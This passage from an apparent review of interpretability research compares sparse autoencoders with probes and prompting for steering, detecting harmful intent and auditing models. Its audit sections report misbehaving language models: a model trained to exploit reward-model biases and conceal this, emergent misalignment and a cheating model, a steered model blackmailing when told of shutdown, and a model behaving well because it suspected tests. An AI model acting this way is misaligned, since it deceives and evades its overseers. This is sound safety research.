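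They also tried using the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept, but this made steering slightly worse, with an average of 0.157. In AxBench, linear probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Both results suggested that a direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it.

### Latents that detect and latents that cause

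In 2024, Goodfire released an interface for steering Llama 3 8B with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). It reported in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that some SAE latents steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire conjectured that a network may build up a feature over several layers, so an edit at one layer changes only part of it. In February 2026, Goodfire announced on the same page that it had deprecated the interface and its API, but gave no reason.

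Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offered a different explanation and a rule for choosing latents. They distinguish input latents, which respond to patterns in the text, from output latents, which affect what the model writes next. For each latent, they list the 20 tokens its direction would promote most if that direction were passed straight to the model's final step. They also find the tokens that activate the latent most strongly, and the input score is the share of those tokens that appear on the list.

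To get the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and turn the latent up strongly. They then find whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, the score is the increase in

(1 − r/V)p

For example, if "hair" had almost no chance of coming next and becomes the top prediction with a probability of 0.8, the score is about 0.8. Computing the score takes one run of the model per latent and no examples of the concept.

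One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it moderately had no obvious effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, apparently because this signalled to later layers that the last word was "primary". By contrast, amplifying a latent in layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

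If this explanation is right, turning up input latents should produce words that often accompany the latent's own word. Arad and colleagues tested this with word co-occurrence statistics and found the expected pattern. For instance, turning up a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses". They also found that high input scores are typical of early layers and high output scores of late layers, and that few latents score high on both.

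The first test of the rule was rather easy to pass. Removing latents with low output scores roughly doubled the number of relevant words in the steered text, while removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. But the relevant words were the same 20 tokens that define the output score, so the result mostly shows that a latent that promotes those tokens once will promote them again.

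AxBench was a better test because its judge scored whether an answer expressed the concept named in the label. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE experiment on Gemma 2 9B with and without their filter. The other figures in the table come from the original study.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
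| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, comparing their filtered result with the original one. Compared with their own unfiltered run, however, the filter raised the score by 86 percent at layer 20 and 21 percent at layer 31. Most of the total rise at layer 31 came before any filtering, which they suggest may be due to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

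The filtered average also excludes every concept whose latent failed the filter, while the other methods were scored on all 500. Someone who wants to steer towards an excluded concept has no latent to use. A fairer comparison would score prompting, LoRA and ReFT-r1 only on the concepts that remain after filtering.

### Better labels

A year later, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) tested the other explanation for the AxBench result, that the labels were bad. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active and found the tag that this share predicted best. They removed latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each site.

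With these labels, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B scored nearly as high as AxBench had reported for LoRA, but still below prompting. The result held in layer 17, which the researchers had not used to tune the method. Prompting improved too, probably because "baseball" is an easier instruction to follow than many automatic labels. But steering had mostly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept, so easier labels don't explain the whole gain. As with Arad and colleagues' filter, steering was tested only on concepts for which the researchers had found a good latent.

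When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score, the results became only slightly worse. This surprised them, and it appears to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the texts that activate a latent are of little use in predicting whether it will steer. The two results may be compatible, because a latent that is active throughout posts about baseball tracks a topic, and a topic affects what comes next more than a single word does. Even so, bad labels seem to explain much of the failure that Arad and colleagues had attributed to the choice of latents.

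Researchers are still revising how they choose which latents to steer. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions are similar to that of a probe for a behaviour often steer about as well as those whose activations correlate best with it, and that picking latents by this correlation is not the best way to steer. The paper connects this with feature splitting. If several neighbouring latents work equally well, successful steering with one of them is poor evidence that it is a unit the network itself uses.

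### Predicting the effect from a latent's connections

The output score predicts the result of steering by first steering a small amount. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner tried to predict the result from a latent's place in the network. They studied latents from a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of dictionary used for attribution graphs, and measured how strongly each latent influences later ones, giving more weight to pairs that tend to be active together.

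Two latents both seemed to mean "green". Both were active when the model read a question about the colour of grass, and both promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second did nothing. Their connections explained the difference, since the first fed latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green", and the second fed latents for the numerical codes programmers use for colours.

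This account implied that the second latent should matter for a different question. When the researchers asked for the numerical code for green and suppressed that latent, the answer changed from green's code to blue's. This experiment is much closer to the test in *Zoom In* than Golden Gate Claude was, because the researchers used the connections to work out where an apparently inert latent would have an effect, and they suppressed a signal instead of forcing it to an extreme value. These latents can also write to several layers, so Goodfire's conjecture that features are spread across layers is less likely to fully explain why some latents fail to steer.

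Goel and colleagues tested how far this generalises using ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent would change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right latent first, and guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Score |
|---|---|
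| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of five, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 would move the right latent from an average rank of about 2.8 to about 2.4. The gain is modest and comes from only ten groups, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The first row may be the more important finding, because latents are usually labelled from the texts that activate them, and in these deliberately difficult groups, using those texts to pick the right latent was barely better than guessing.

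The researchers also tested the method on a safety scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and finds material it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Among several latents related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested it would make the model act on desperation rather than just discuss it. As predicted, amplifying that latent led the model to blackmail, while amplifying the others did not. The experiment doesn't show that the same latent would cause blackmail in an unsteered model.

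The distinction between detecting and causing was a progressive repair by Lakatos's standard. The distinction itself only explained failures that researchers had already seen, but they used both rules built on it to predict which latents would work, and those predictions did better than chance. The output score supports the theory behind SAEs less than the connections do, because researchers could compute a similar score for any direction, whether or not it matched a unit of the network. The prediction from the connections depends on the claim that latents form circuits, but there is still little evidence for it.

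Both rules help researchers find latents that have the intended effect, but neither supports the strong prediction, because they were not tests of whether those latents have fewer side effects than a prompt. AxBench cannot show this either, because a latent that made a model mention abortion fluently and follow every instruction could get full marks even if it also changed the model's answers about immigration.

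## Detection: sparse dictionaries against simple linear probes

Detection checks whether a concept is already present in a model's activations, rather than adding one as steering does. A company might use it to find out whether a user is asking its model for help with something harmful. The usual tool is a linear probe, which AxBench had found to be among the best detection methods. Many researchers still expected SAEs to have an advantage on kinds of text that were not in the probe's training data.

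### Why a few latents should generalise better

Suppose every harmful request in some training data is an instruction and every harmless one is a question. Let "danger" be 1 for requests that involve something dangerous, and "question" be 1 for questions. An ordinary probe, also called a dense probe because it can use every coordinate of the activations, may use both features and compute danger minus question, because the training data doesn't favor either one.

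| Request | In the training data | Danger − question | Danger alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless question | Yes | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful question | No | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless instruction | No | 0 | 0 |

The dense probe separates the training data perfectly but cannot tell the two new kinds of request apart. A sparse probe may use only a few SAE latents, a limit meant to make it rely on the real concept rather than accidental correlations. If it uses a latent for danger, it classifies all four kinds of request correctly. But a latent for questions separates the training data just as well, and a sparse probe that used it would get both new kinds wrong.

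An early result from Anthropic was encouraging for sparse dictionaries. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise requests related to biological weapons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On requests translated into other languages or encodings, a classifier using SAE latents scored 0.96 and one using raw activations scored 0.90. On requests written by people, raw activations did slightly better. The study was preliminary and covered only one topic, and the SAE had received extra training on biology.

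### Google DeepMind's test

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a fuller test in March 2025, in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so they looked for a useful task with a measurable result. They reasoned that SAEs should already make something new possible if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious goals.

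The task was to recognise harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, whether or not the model would have refused them. The harmful training prompts came from a public safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks (text that people use to get round a model's safety training) to some harmful prompts. Other prompts kept their alarming wording but asked only for something harmless, such as a word count.

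The team used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets, including one of prompts that look toxic but are not. The jailbreaks and innocuous requests among these 3,850 had not appeared in training.

The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Probes with a single latent could not fit the training set, so the team then allowed between 2 and 50 latents. Five closed most of the gap, and about 20 were enough to fit the training prompts and do nearly perfectly on the validation ones. Smith and colleagues had predicted that sparse probes would do better than the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts, but they did distinctly worse.

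The SAEs' training data might have been the problem. The public SAEs for this model were trained on ordinary documents rather than the model's conversations, so they may have lacked latents for things that matter mainly in chats. Training them further on conversations helped, as did training new SAEs on conversations from the start, but the improvement closed only about half the gap.

To remove the limit on the number of latents, the team also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations and compared them with probes on the original activations. The reconstruction probes scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower after the extra training on conversations. The SAE had therefore discarded information that was useful mainly for new kinds of prompt.

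The test could not show a meaningful advantage for SAEs because the baseline already scored 0.999. An SAE also helped improve the dense probe's training data. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

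The team decided to deprioritise research on SAEs but keep them as one tool among others. It based this decision partly on other groups' negative results on detection, steering and removing knowledge from models, and on known defects such as absorption. The team thought SAEs were unlikely to lead to a major advance and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It was impressed by how well linear probes had done, and suggested using them to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

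### One hundred and thirteen datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, because a single task can happen to suit one method. The tasks included deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a headline appeared on the front page. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

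The study had five baselines that used raw activations: logistic regression (the standard linear probe), regression on a few principal components, a nearest-neighbour classifier, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a small neural network. The SAE probes mostly used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

Anyone who tries many classifiers and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some winners by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues used a method they called a "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the classifier that did best on validation data and scored only that one on the test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added, so the difference shows how much a practitioner would gain from having SAEs. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for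 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone.

They had expected this, because an SAE loses some information and a dense probe with enough good data needs little guidance. The main test used four harder conditions, in which they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5 percent, flipped up to half of the labels, or tested on unfamiliar inputs such as translations. In the last two conditions, the validation data could not guide the choice of probe, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. SAEs did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the four conditions, and they often did worse on unfamiliar inputs.

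For example, one latent identified English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with a score of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French sentences because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. This is the opposite of Anthropic's result on translated requests. Kantamneni and colleagues also had a language model rank latents by how relevant their descriptions seemed, and dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the score on unfamiliar inputs on two of three datasets, by 0.024 and 0.052, but most of the loss remained, so accidental correlations were not the main problem.

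The lead researchers, Kantamneni and Engels, were optimistic at first. In late 2024, they published early results from over 60 datasets under the title *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* SAE probes beat the baselines in 27 percent of comparisons, in 35 percent of those with fewer than 34 training examples, and on more than 60 percent of datasets when many labels were wrong. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they described how such gains disappeared.

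| Early result | Fairer comparison | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs win on many datasets with wrong labels | Choose the classifier without looking at the test data | No reliable gain |
| SAEs win on 19.6 percent of datasets when they use every token | Give the baselines every token too | 8.7 percent |
| Latents reveal flaws in datasets | Look at the tokens that most excite an ordinary probe | The probe reveals the same flaws |

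The second row is also relevant to *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025), which reported that SAE classifiers beat probes on raw activations in most tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues replied that those baseline probes were given only one token.

Sparse dictionaries did keep one advantage over linear probes, on a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Many of the labels turned out to be doubtful. A single latent for ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as logistic regression, but did considerably better on the sentences whose labels appeared to be wrong. This comparison favours the latent, because a classifier that agrees with the dataset on those sentences is wrong by definition. Any method that fits the labels loosely has an advantage there.

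The study also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. The newer ones did slightly better at detection, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers had mostly designed them to reconstruct activations more accurately at a given sparsity, and progress on that measure had not clearly improved detection.

### Personal data at Rakuten

A commercial test had a different result. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (October 2025) describes a system that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire could not train on customers' real messages for privacy reasons, so it used synthetic ones. The system's probes read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the main one.

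SAE probes found more of the personal data in real English and Japanese messages than probes on raw activations did, and their performance dropped less from synthetic to real messages. This matched the prediction from the original argument, but it surprised Goodfire after so many negative results. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

The post's most striking figures come from comparisons with prompted models. The SAE probe reached an F1 score of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent for prompting the same Llama model to find the data. The savings of 10 to 500 times are relative to prompting other models, and probes on raw activations achieve them too. Goodfire also fine-tuned a much smaller language model for the task, which matched the SAE probes at finding the exact extent of each item and beat them when partial matches counted. Goodfire's case for probes is that a company can add new ones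 at little cost, without retraining a model.

Goodfire's comparison with raw activations also differed from DeepMind's. Goodfire tried several types of classifier and kept the best for each kind of input, which was a random forest for latents and XGBoost for raw activations. Both methods build decision trees that usually split on one number at a time. This suits latents, which are supposed to have individual meanings, better than it suits the coordinates of a residual stream. Goodfire also tested attention probes, which avoid this problem by combining coordinates. They came closer but still did worse than the latents.

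Goodfire gives several possible reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other tests. Its SAE may have had less feature splitting because it had only 8 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, compared with about 32 times in most earlier work. The probes labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. In a separate comparison on synthetic data, SAE probes had no advantage on English-only text. Until researchers vary each of these factors separately, they can't predict which tasks will favour an SAE.

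### What the failed prediction counts against

The prediction depended on the assumptions that a network builds concepts such as harmful intent from a few features, that SAE latents match those features, and that a classifier restricted to a few of those latents generalises better. If any of these assumptions is false, that could explain why the prediction failed.

In a public exchange about DeepMind's results, Nanda said that a complete and crisp decomposition into concepts should have done better. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, blamed the assumption about generalisation instead. He answered that sparse probes might not generalise much better than dense ones even if an SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. He thought the experiment tested the claim that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which concerns interpretability in general rather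 than SAEs. Nanda replied that such a large gap still implied a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a true concept or because the SAEs were poor.

A reader of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* explained how a perfect SAE could do worse than a dense probe. Some concepts, such as whether one sentence follows logically from another, may be made of many features, or may not exist as features in the layer under study. A dense probe can still add up hundreds of weak clues, which a sparse probe cannot do. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should outperform a dense probe.

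The evidence so far counts against both the SAEs and the argument about generalisation. A perfect dictionary would keep the information that matters for unfamiliar prompts, and its latent for living rooms would respond in French if the network's own feature did. But the argument also depended on dense probes picking up accidental correlations, and on DeepMind's cleaned data they barely did. With few such correlations to exclude, limiting the number of latents a probe can use mostly removes useful information.

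Researchers could separate the two explanations by building sparse probes from known features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) did something similar with artificial activations. They compressed known features into fewer dimensions, then tested classifiers on combinations of features that had not occurred together in training. When they used the true dictionary and worked out the active features separately for each input, the classifier was right about 97 percent of the time. SAEs offered no consistent advantage over raw activations. Applying the same per-input procedure to the SAE's dictionary did not help much, because many of its directions were wrong.

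This supports Nanda's side, but the label in these experiments depended on a single feature by design, and harmful intent may depend on several. On Gemma 2 2B, an older method of learning dictionaries averaged 95.8 percent accuracy over eight datasets, compared with 95.6 for linear probes and 94.6 for an SAE. The lead is small, and the test texts were similar to the training texts, so the prediction that better dictionaries will generalise better in real models is still untested.

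Barin-Pacela and colleagues also point out that a linear probe may fail to read a concept even if the network represents it as a direction, because other features interfere. In theory, if a network has a million features and 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from about 920 dimensions, but a linear one needs about 20,000, and typical models have only a few thousand.

This makes the success of DeepMind's dense probe more informative. If other features had interfered badly with harmful intent, the probe should have failed on prompts that combined harmful requests with new jailbreaks. Its score of 0.999 is therefore evidence that the model represents at least this concept linearly. The score doesn't show that the model uses this direction, or that harmful intent is a single feature, since a probe can combine many features into one direction, as with the dog heads in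 Olah's example. DeepMind's result counts against the expectation that a dictionary trained without labels will contain the directions people most want to monitor, but it is hard to read as evidence against the belief that networks represent concepts as directions.

The labels also came from people, and the model's own concept of harm may be slightly different. One reader of DeepMind's post suggested using latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. Failure at that task would be stronger evidence against SAEs, because they are supposed to be good at finding the model's own concepts.

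### Discovering concepts instead of detecting them

Another reply is that detection was the wrong job for SAEs. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish acting on known concepts from discovering unknown ones. Training a detector or steering a model starts with a known concept, whereas a researcher asking what makes people click on some headlines more than others still has to find the concept. An SAE can provide thousands of candidates because, unlike a linear probe, it needs no labels.

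An SAE's defects also matter less for discovery. Suppose researchers use a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract more clicks, but the latent misses some of these headlines. They can have every headline labelled for whether it mentions a protest and test the hypothesis on those labels, without using the latent again. When a latent is used for detection, no such later step corrects its misses. In a study that Peng and colleagues cite, Movva and others found that SAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and people rated the hypotheses as more helpful.

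Peng and colleagues drew this distinction after the main results were known, so its fit with those results is weak evidence for it. They also accept that some results on known concepts now favour SAEs, and the Rakuten system is another example. DeepMind's question-mark latent fits the distinction better, since it was a useful discovery made during a failed attempt at detection. Yet Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could expose flaws of this kind too. Kantamneni and Engels suspect that these probes would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest clue, because a probe merges all its clues into one direction while an SAE lists them separately.

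One commenter replying to Marks agreed that SAEs could help generate hypotheses, but thought it unclear whether they do so better than other methods, especially ones that need little access to a model or no expensive training. If Peng and colleagues are right, SAEs should beat those methods when investigators don't know what they are looking for.

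## Audits: whether looking inside a model finds what nobody was looking for

If sparse dictionaries are better at discovering concepts than at detecting known ones, they should be most useful in safety audits. An auditor who suspects a particular fault can test the model's behaviour for it or train a probe. Unlike these methods, interpretability could reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for, because they should appear among the model's features even if nobody has labelled them.

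Audit games come closer to testing this prediction than detection benchmarks, which cannot test it because researchers choose the concept and label examples of it in advance. In an audit game, one team trains a hidden aim into a model, and auditors who don't know the aim have to find it. The auditors must work out what to ask, and the first team knows whether their answer is right. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) presents such games as a way to check whether audits miss anything, which is otherwise very hard to establish.

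Not every successful audit supports the theory of features and circuits, because auditors can succeed by searching the training data, questioning the model, or using its activations without splitting them into features.

### The fictional Oxford study

Companies often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores their answers. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an audit game about a model whose hidden aim was to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model learned its aim. The model was first trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving high scores to recipes with chocolate and low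 scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, auditors had to find the common cause of these odd behaviours.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human teams found the aim. But according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that had enabled auditors to win did so by helping them trace the odd behaviour to the training data.

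People can play a given auditing game only once, so *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* replaced them with AI agents, which can start afresh each time. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may have served as a search engine for incriminating texts, or SAEs may learn latents only for concepts that are common in their training data. On either explanation, the SAE helped only when its training data described the hidden aim, so it would be little use for finding a fault that no document describes.

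### A toxic persona in GPT-4o

The best case for SAEs as a tool of discovery comes from OpenAI. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million latents. They measured each latent's average activation on 44 questions before and after harmful training, steered the model with each of the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most, and then focused on the ten that affected misalignment most strongly.

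The strongest latent was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down reduced such answers in the misaligned models. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its earliest training texts, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, including their other behaviors.

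The latent also helped predict misalignment. The rise in its activity separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in the main comparison. When the researchers mixed bad examples into good training data, its activity rose substantially even when only 5 percent of the examples were bad. Tests of the models' answers found misalignment only at about 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive. This third result is the best of the three because the researchers had chosen the latent by studying models trained on bad advice, not models that cheat.

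It is harder to credit the latent with repairing the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reduce misalignment to 0.1 percent, and developers could have tried that without an SAE.

Wang and colleagues also knew what they were looking for, since they had questions that brought out the misbehaviour and a grader that detected it. When they ignored those questions and ranked latents only by how much their activation rose on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona and three latents for sarcasm were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have to recognise them there. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which uses a similar method, describes choosing latents by hand and prioritising those whose descriptions mention jailbreaks, harmful content, manipulation or mockery. Choosing this way can reveal a familiar kind of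 misbehaviour in a new place, but may miss a kind that nobody has thought of.

The SAE helped here by supplying a list of labelled candidates to test. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with it than with simpler methods, though this is their impression and they did not measure the difference. The explanation requires a direction that influences the model's behaviour, but as with other steering results, that direction need not be one of the network's own units.

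### A model that recognised its tests

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. It never did, but over 80 percent of the time it remarked that the scenario seemed to be a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an investigation into whether the model's good behaviour depended on suspecting a test.

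The researchers used an SAE to compare an early version of the model with the final one. The ten latents whose activations had increased most on scenarios of this kind included some for fake or fictional content. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions and observed how the model behaved. Ten were SAE latents, and the other four were computed from pairs of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

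All 14 interventions made the model mention tests less often, and some raised the rate of misbehaviour from zero to as much as 8 or 9 percent. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect depended on which latents the researchers chose. The effect was smaller in scenarios about sabotaging research and absent from scenarios about financial crime. In an earlier, unsteered version of the model, the latents' activations predicted only weakly which responses would be misaligned.

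This audit added evidence that the model's suspicion of being tested affected its behaviour, which the model's remarks alone could not establish. It did not uncover an unsuspected fault, because the suspicion was already plain from those remarks.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) praised the work but argued that it had succeeded by subtracting activations for a single pair of prompts, and that ambitious reverse engineering had been useless. This is a little unfair to SAEs, since suppressing latents worked too. In longer audits, one latent and one prompt-pair direction each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. But an auditor without an SAE could have reached the same conclusion. The result fits the view that concepts correspond to directions, but the prompt-pair method also relies on that view, and the result gives no reason to think that an auditor needs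 an SAE.

### Averaging over a whole turn

The lists of latents that had risen most in Claude Sonnet 4.5 also included one for colons in JSON, a data format, and one for word fragments. Auditors have to find the interesting latents among entries like these, and the task grows with the length of the transcript. An SAE with 128 active latents per token produces 128,000 activations for a 1,000-token reply.

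In June 2026, Anthropic published preliminary results from SAEs that avoid this growth. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) average the activation vectors over a user's or assistant's whole turn in a conversation and train the SAE to reconstruct the average. Details that vary from word to word tend to cancel out, while a topic or tone that lasts through the turn remains.

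In one example, an assistant says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. Ordinary latents identified the subject as digits and arithmetic, while an averaged latent had the label "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". That label would be useful to an auditor, but the latent may respond to a type of puzzle that assistants usually get wrong rather than to the mistake itself. Changing the answer to 88 and checking whether the latent stays active would help show which it responds to.

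Der and colleagues picked that example by hand. In a broader comparison, a language model preferred the averaged latents 77 percent of the time as a complete description of a turn. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74 percent of the time using the averaged latents, compared with 95 percent using ordinary latents.

Neither figure measures whether auditors find hidden faults, and averaging could conceal a fault that affects only a few tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged the input to a newer tool. As the average covered more tokens, the tool became worse at revealing a word that a model was keeping secret. It became better at revealing that a model had made something up, until the average extended beyond the invented passage.

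### Activations translated into text

That tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), follows the same plan as an SAE but puts English text in place of the list of latents. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation vector h into a short description. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

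averaged over many vectors. Nothing in this loss requires the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. At that stage the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80 percent.

The researchers then returned to the game with the fictional Oxford study and trained both an NLA and an SAE on general text only. Anthropic reports that AI auditors with the NLA but no access to the target's training data found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 percent of attempts. Auditors without the NLA succeeded in under 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the exploitation of reward models. The SAE did not help even when auditors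 could also search the training data.

This is a success for looking inside models, though the auditors still failed at least 85 percent of the time and some of the researchers' choices helped the NLA. The researchers placed it at the layer where earlier work had found a latent for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose. When auditors had only the collection of texts that contained the invented documents, they often found those documents almost at once with plain search, and the NLA added nothing.

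The verbaliser started as a copy of the target model, so it too had learned about the Oxford study. Given an activation from a recipe with chocolate, it might write about known biases of reward models using what it had learned itself, even if the target was not representing that idea at the time. This could seriously weaken the claim that the text describes what the model is computing, though it would hardly matter to an auditor who only wants to know what training put into the model.

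A verbaliser may also guess the text around an activation and describe that instead. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) controls for this well by giving the same user message to three models that conceal different words, so the message cannot reveal which word a particular model is hiding.

NLAs have had their most convincing success outside the game. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language, and they later found such examples. They already knew about the fault, so the NLA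 helped them explain it, not discover it, but their guess about the cause was specific and could easily have been wrong.

They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They read the NLA's descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description showed suspicion. In one coding test, they counted 16 percent of transcripts, although the model never voiced any suspicion, compared with less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations on claude.ai. As they had expected, the rate rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being in a test, and fell or stayed the same when they made the tests more realistic. But in the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model voiced it, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

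NLAs did not need the theory of features and circuits for any of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box and the method non-mechanistic, because nobody can tell which part of an activation led to which words. The method's successes support the claim that activations contain information missing from a model's answers. That claim is much weaker than the programme's core claim, since it would be true even if nobody could understand how the model uses the information.

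### Compared with questioning the model

Even the weaker claim needs a baseline, because a capable reader might infer the same information from the text alone. Bazzani and Mossing found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, identified an essay writer's native language better from NLA descriptions than from the essay. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essay alone, which leaves less for an NLA to add. They also cite work by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that read activations, including NLAs, were no better at predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behaviour than a method that used only the transcript.

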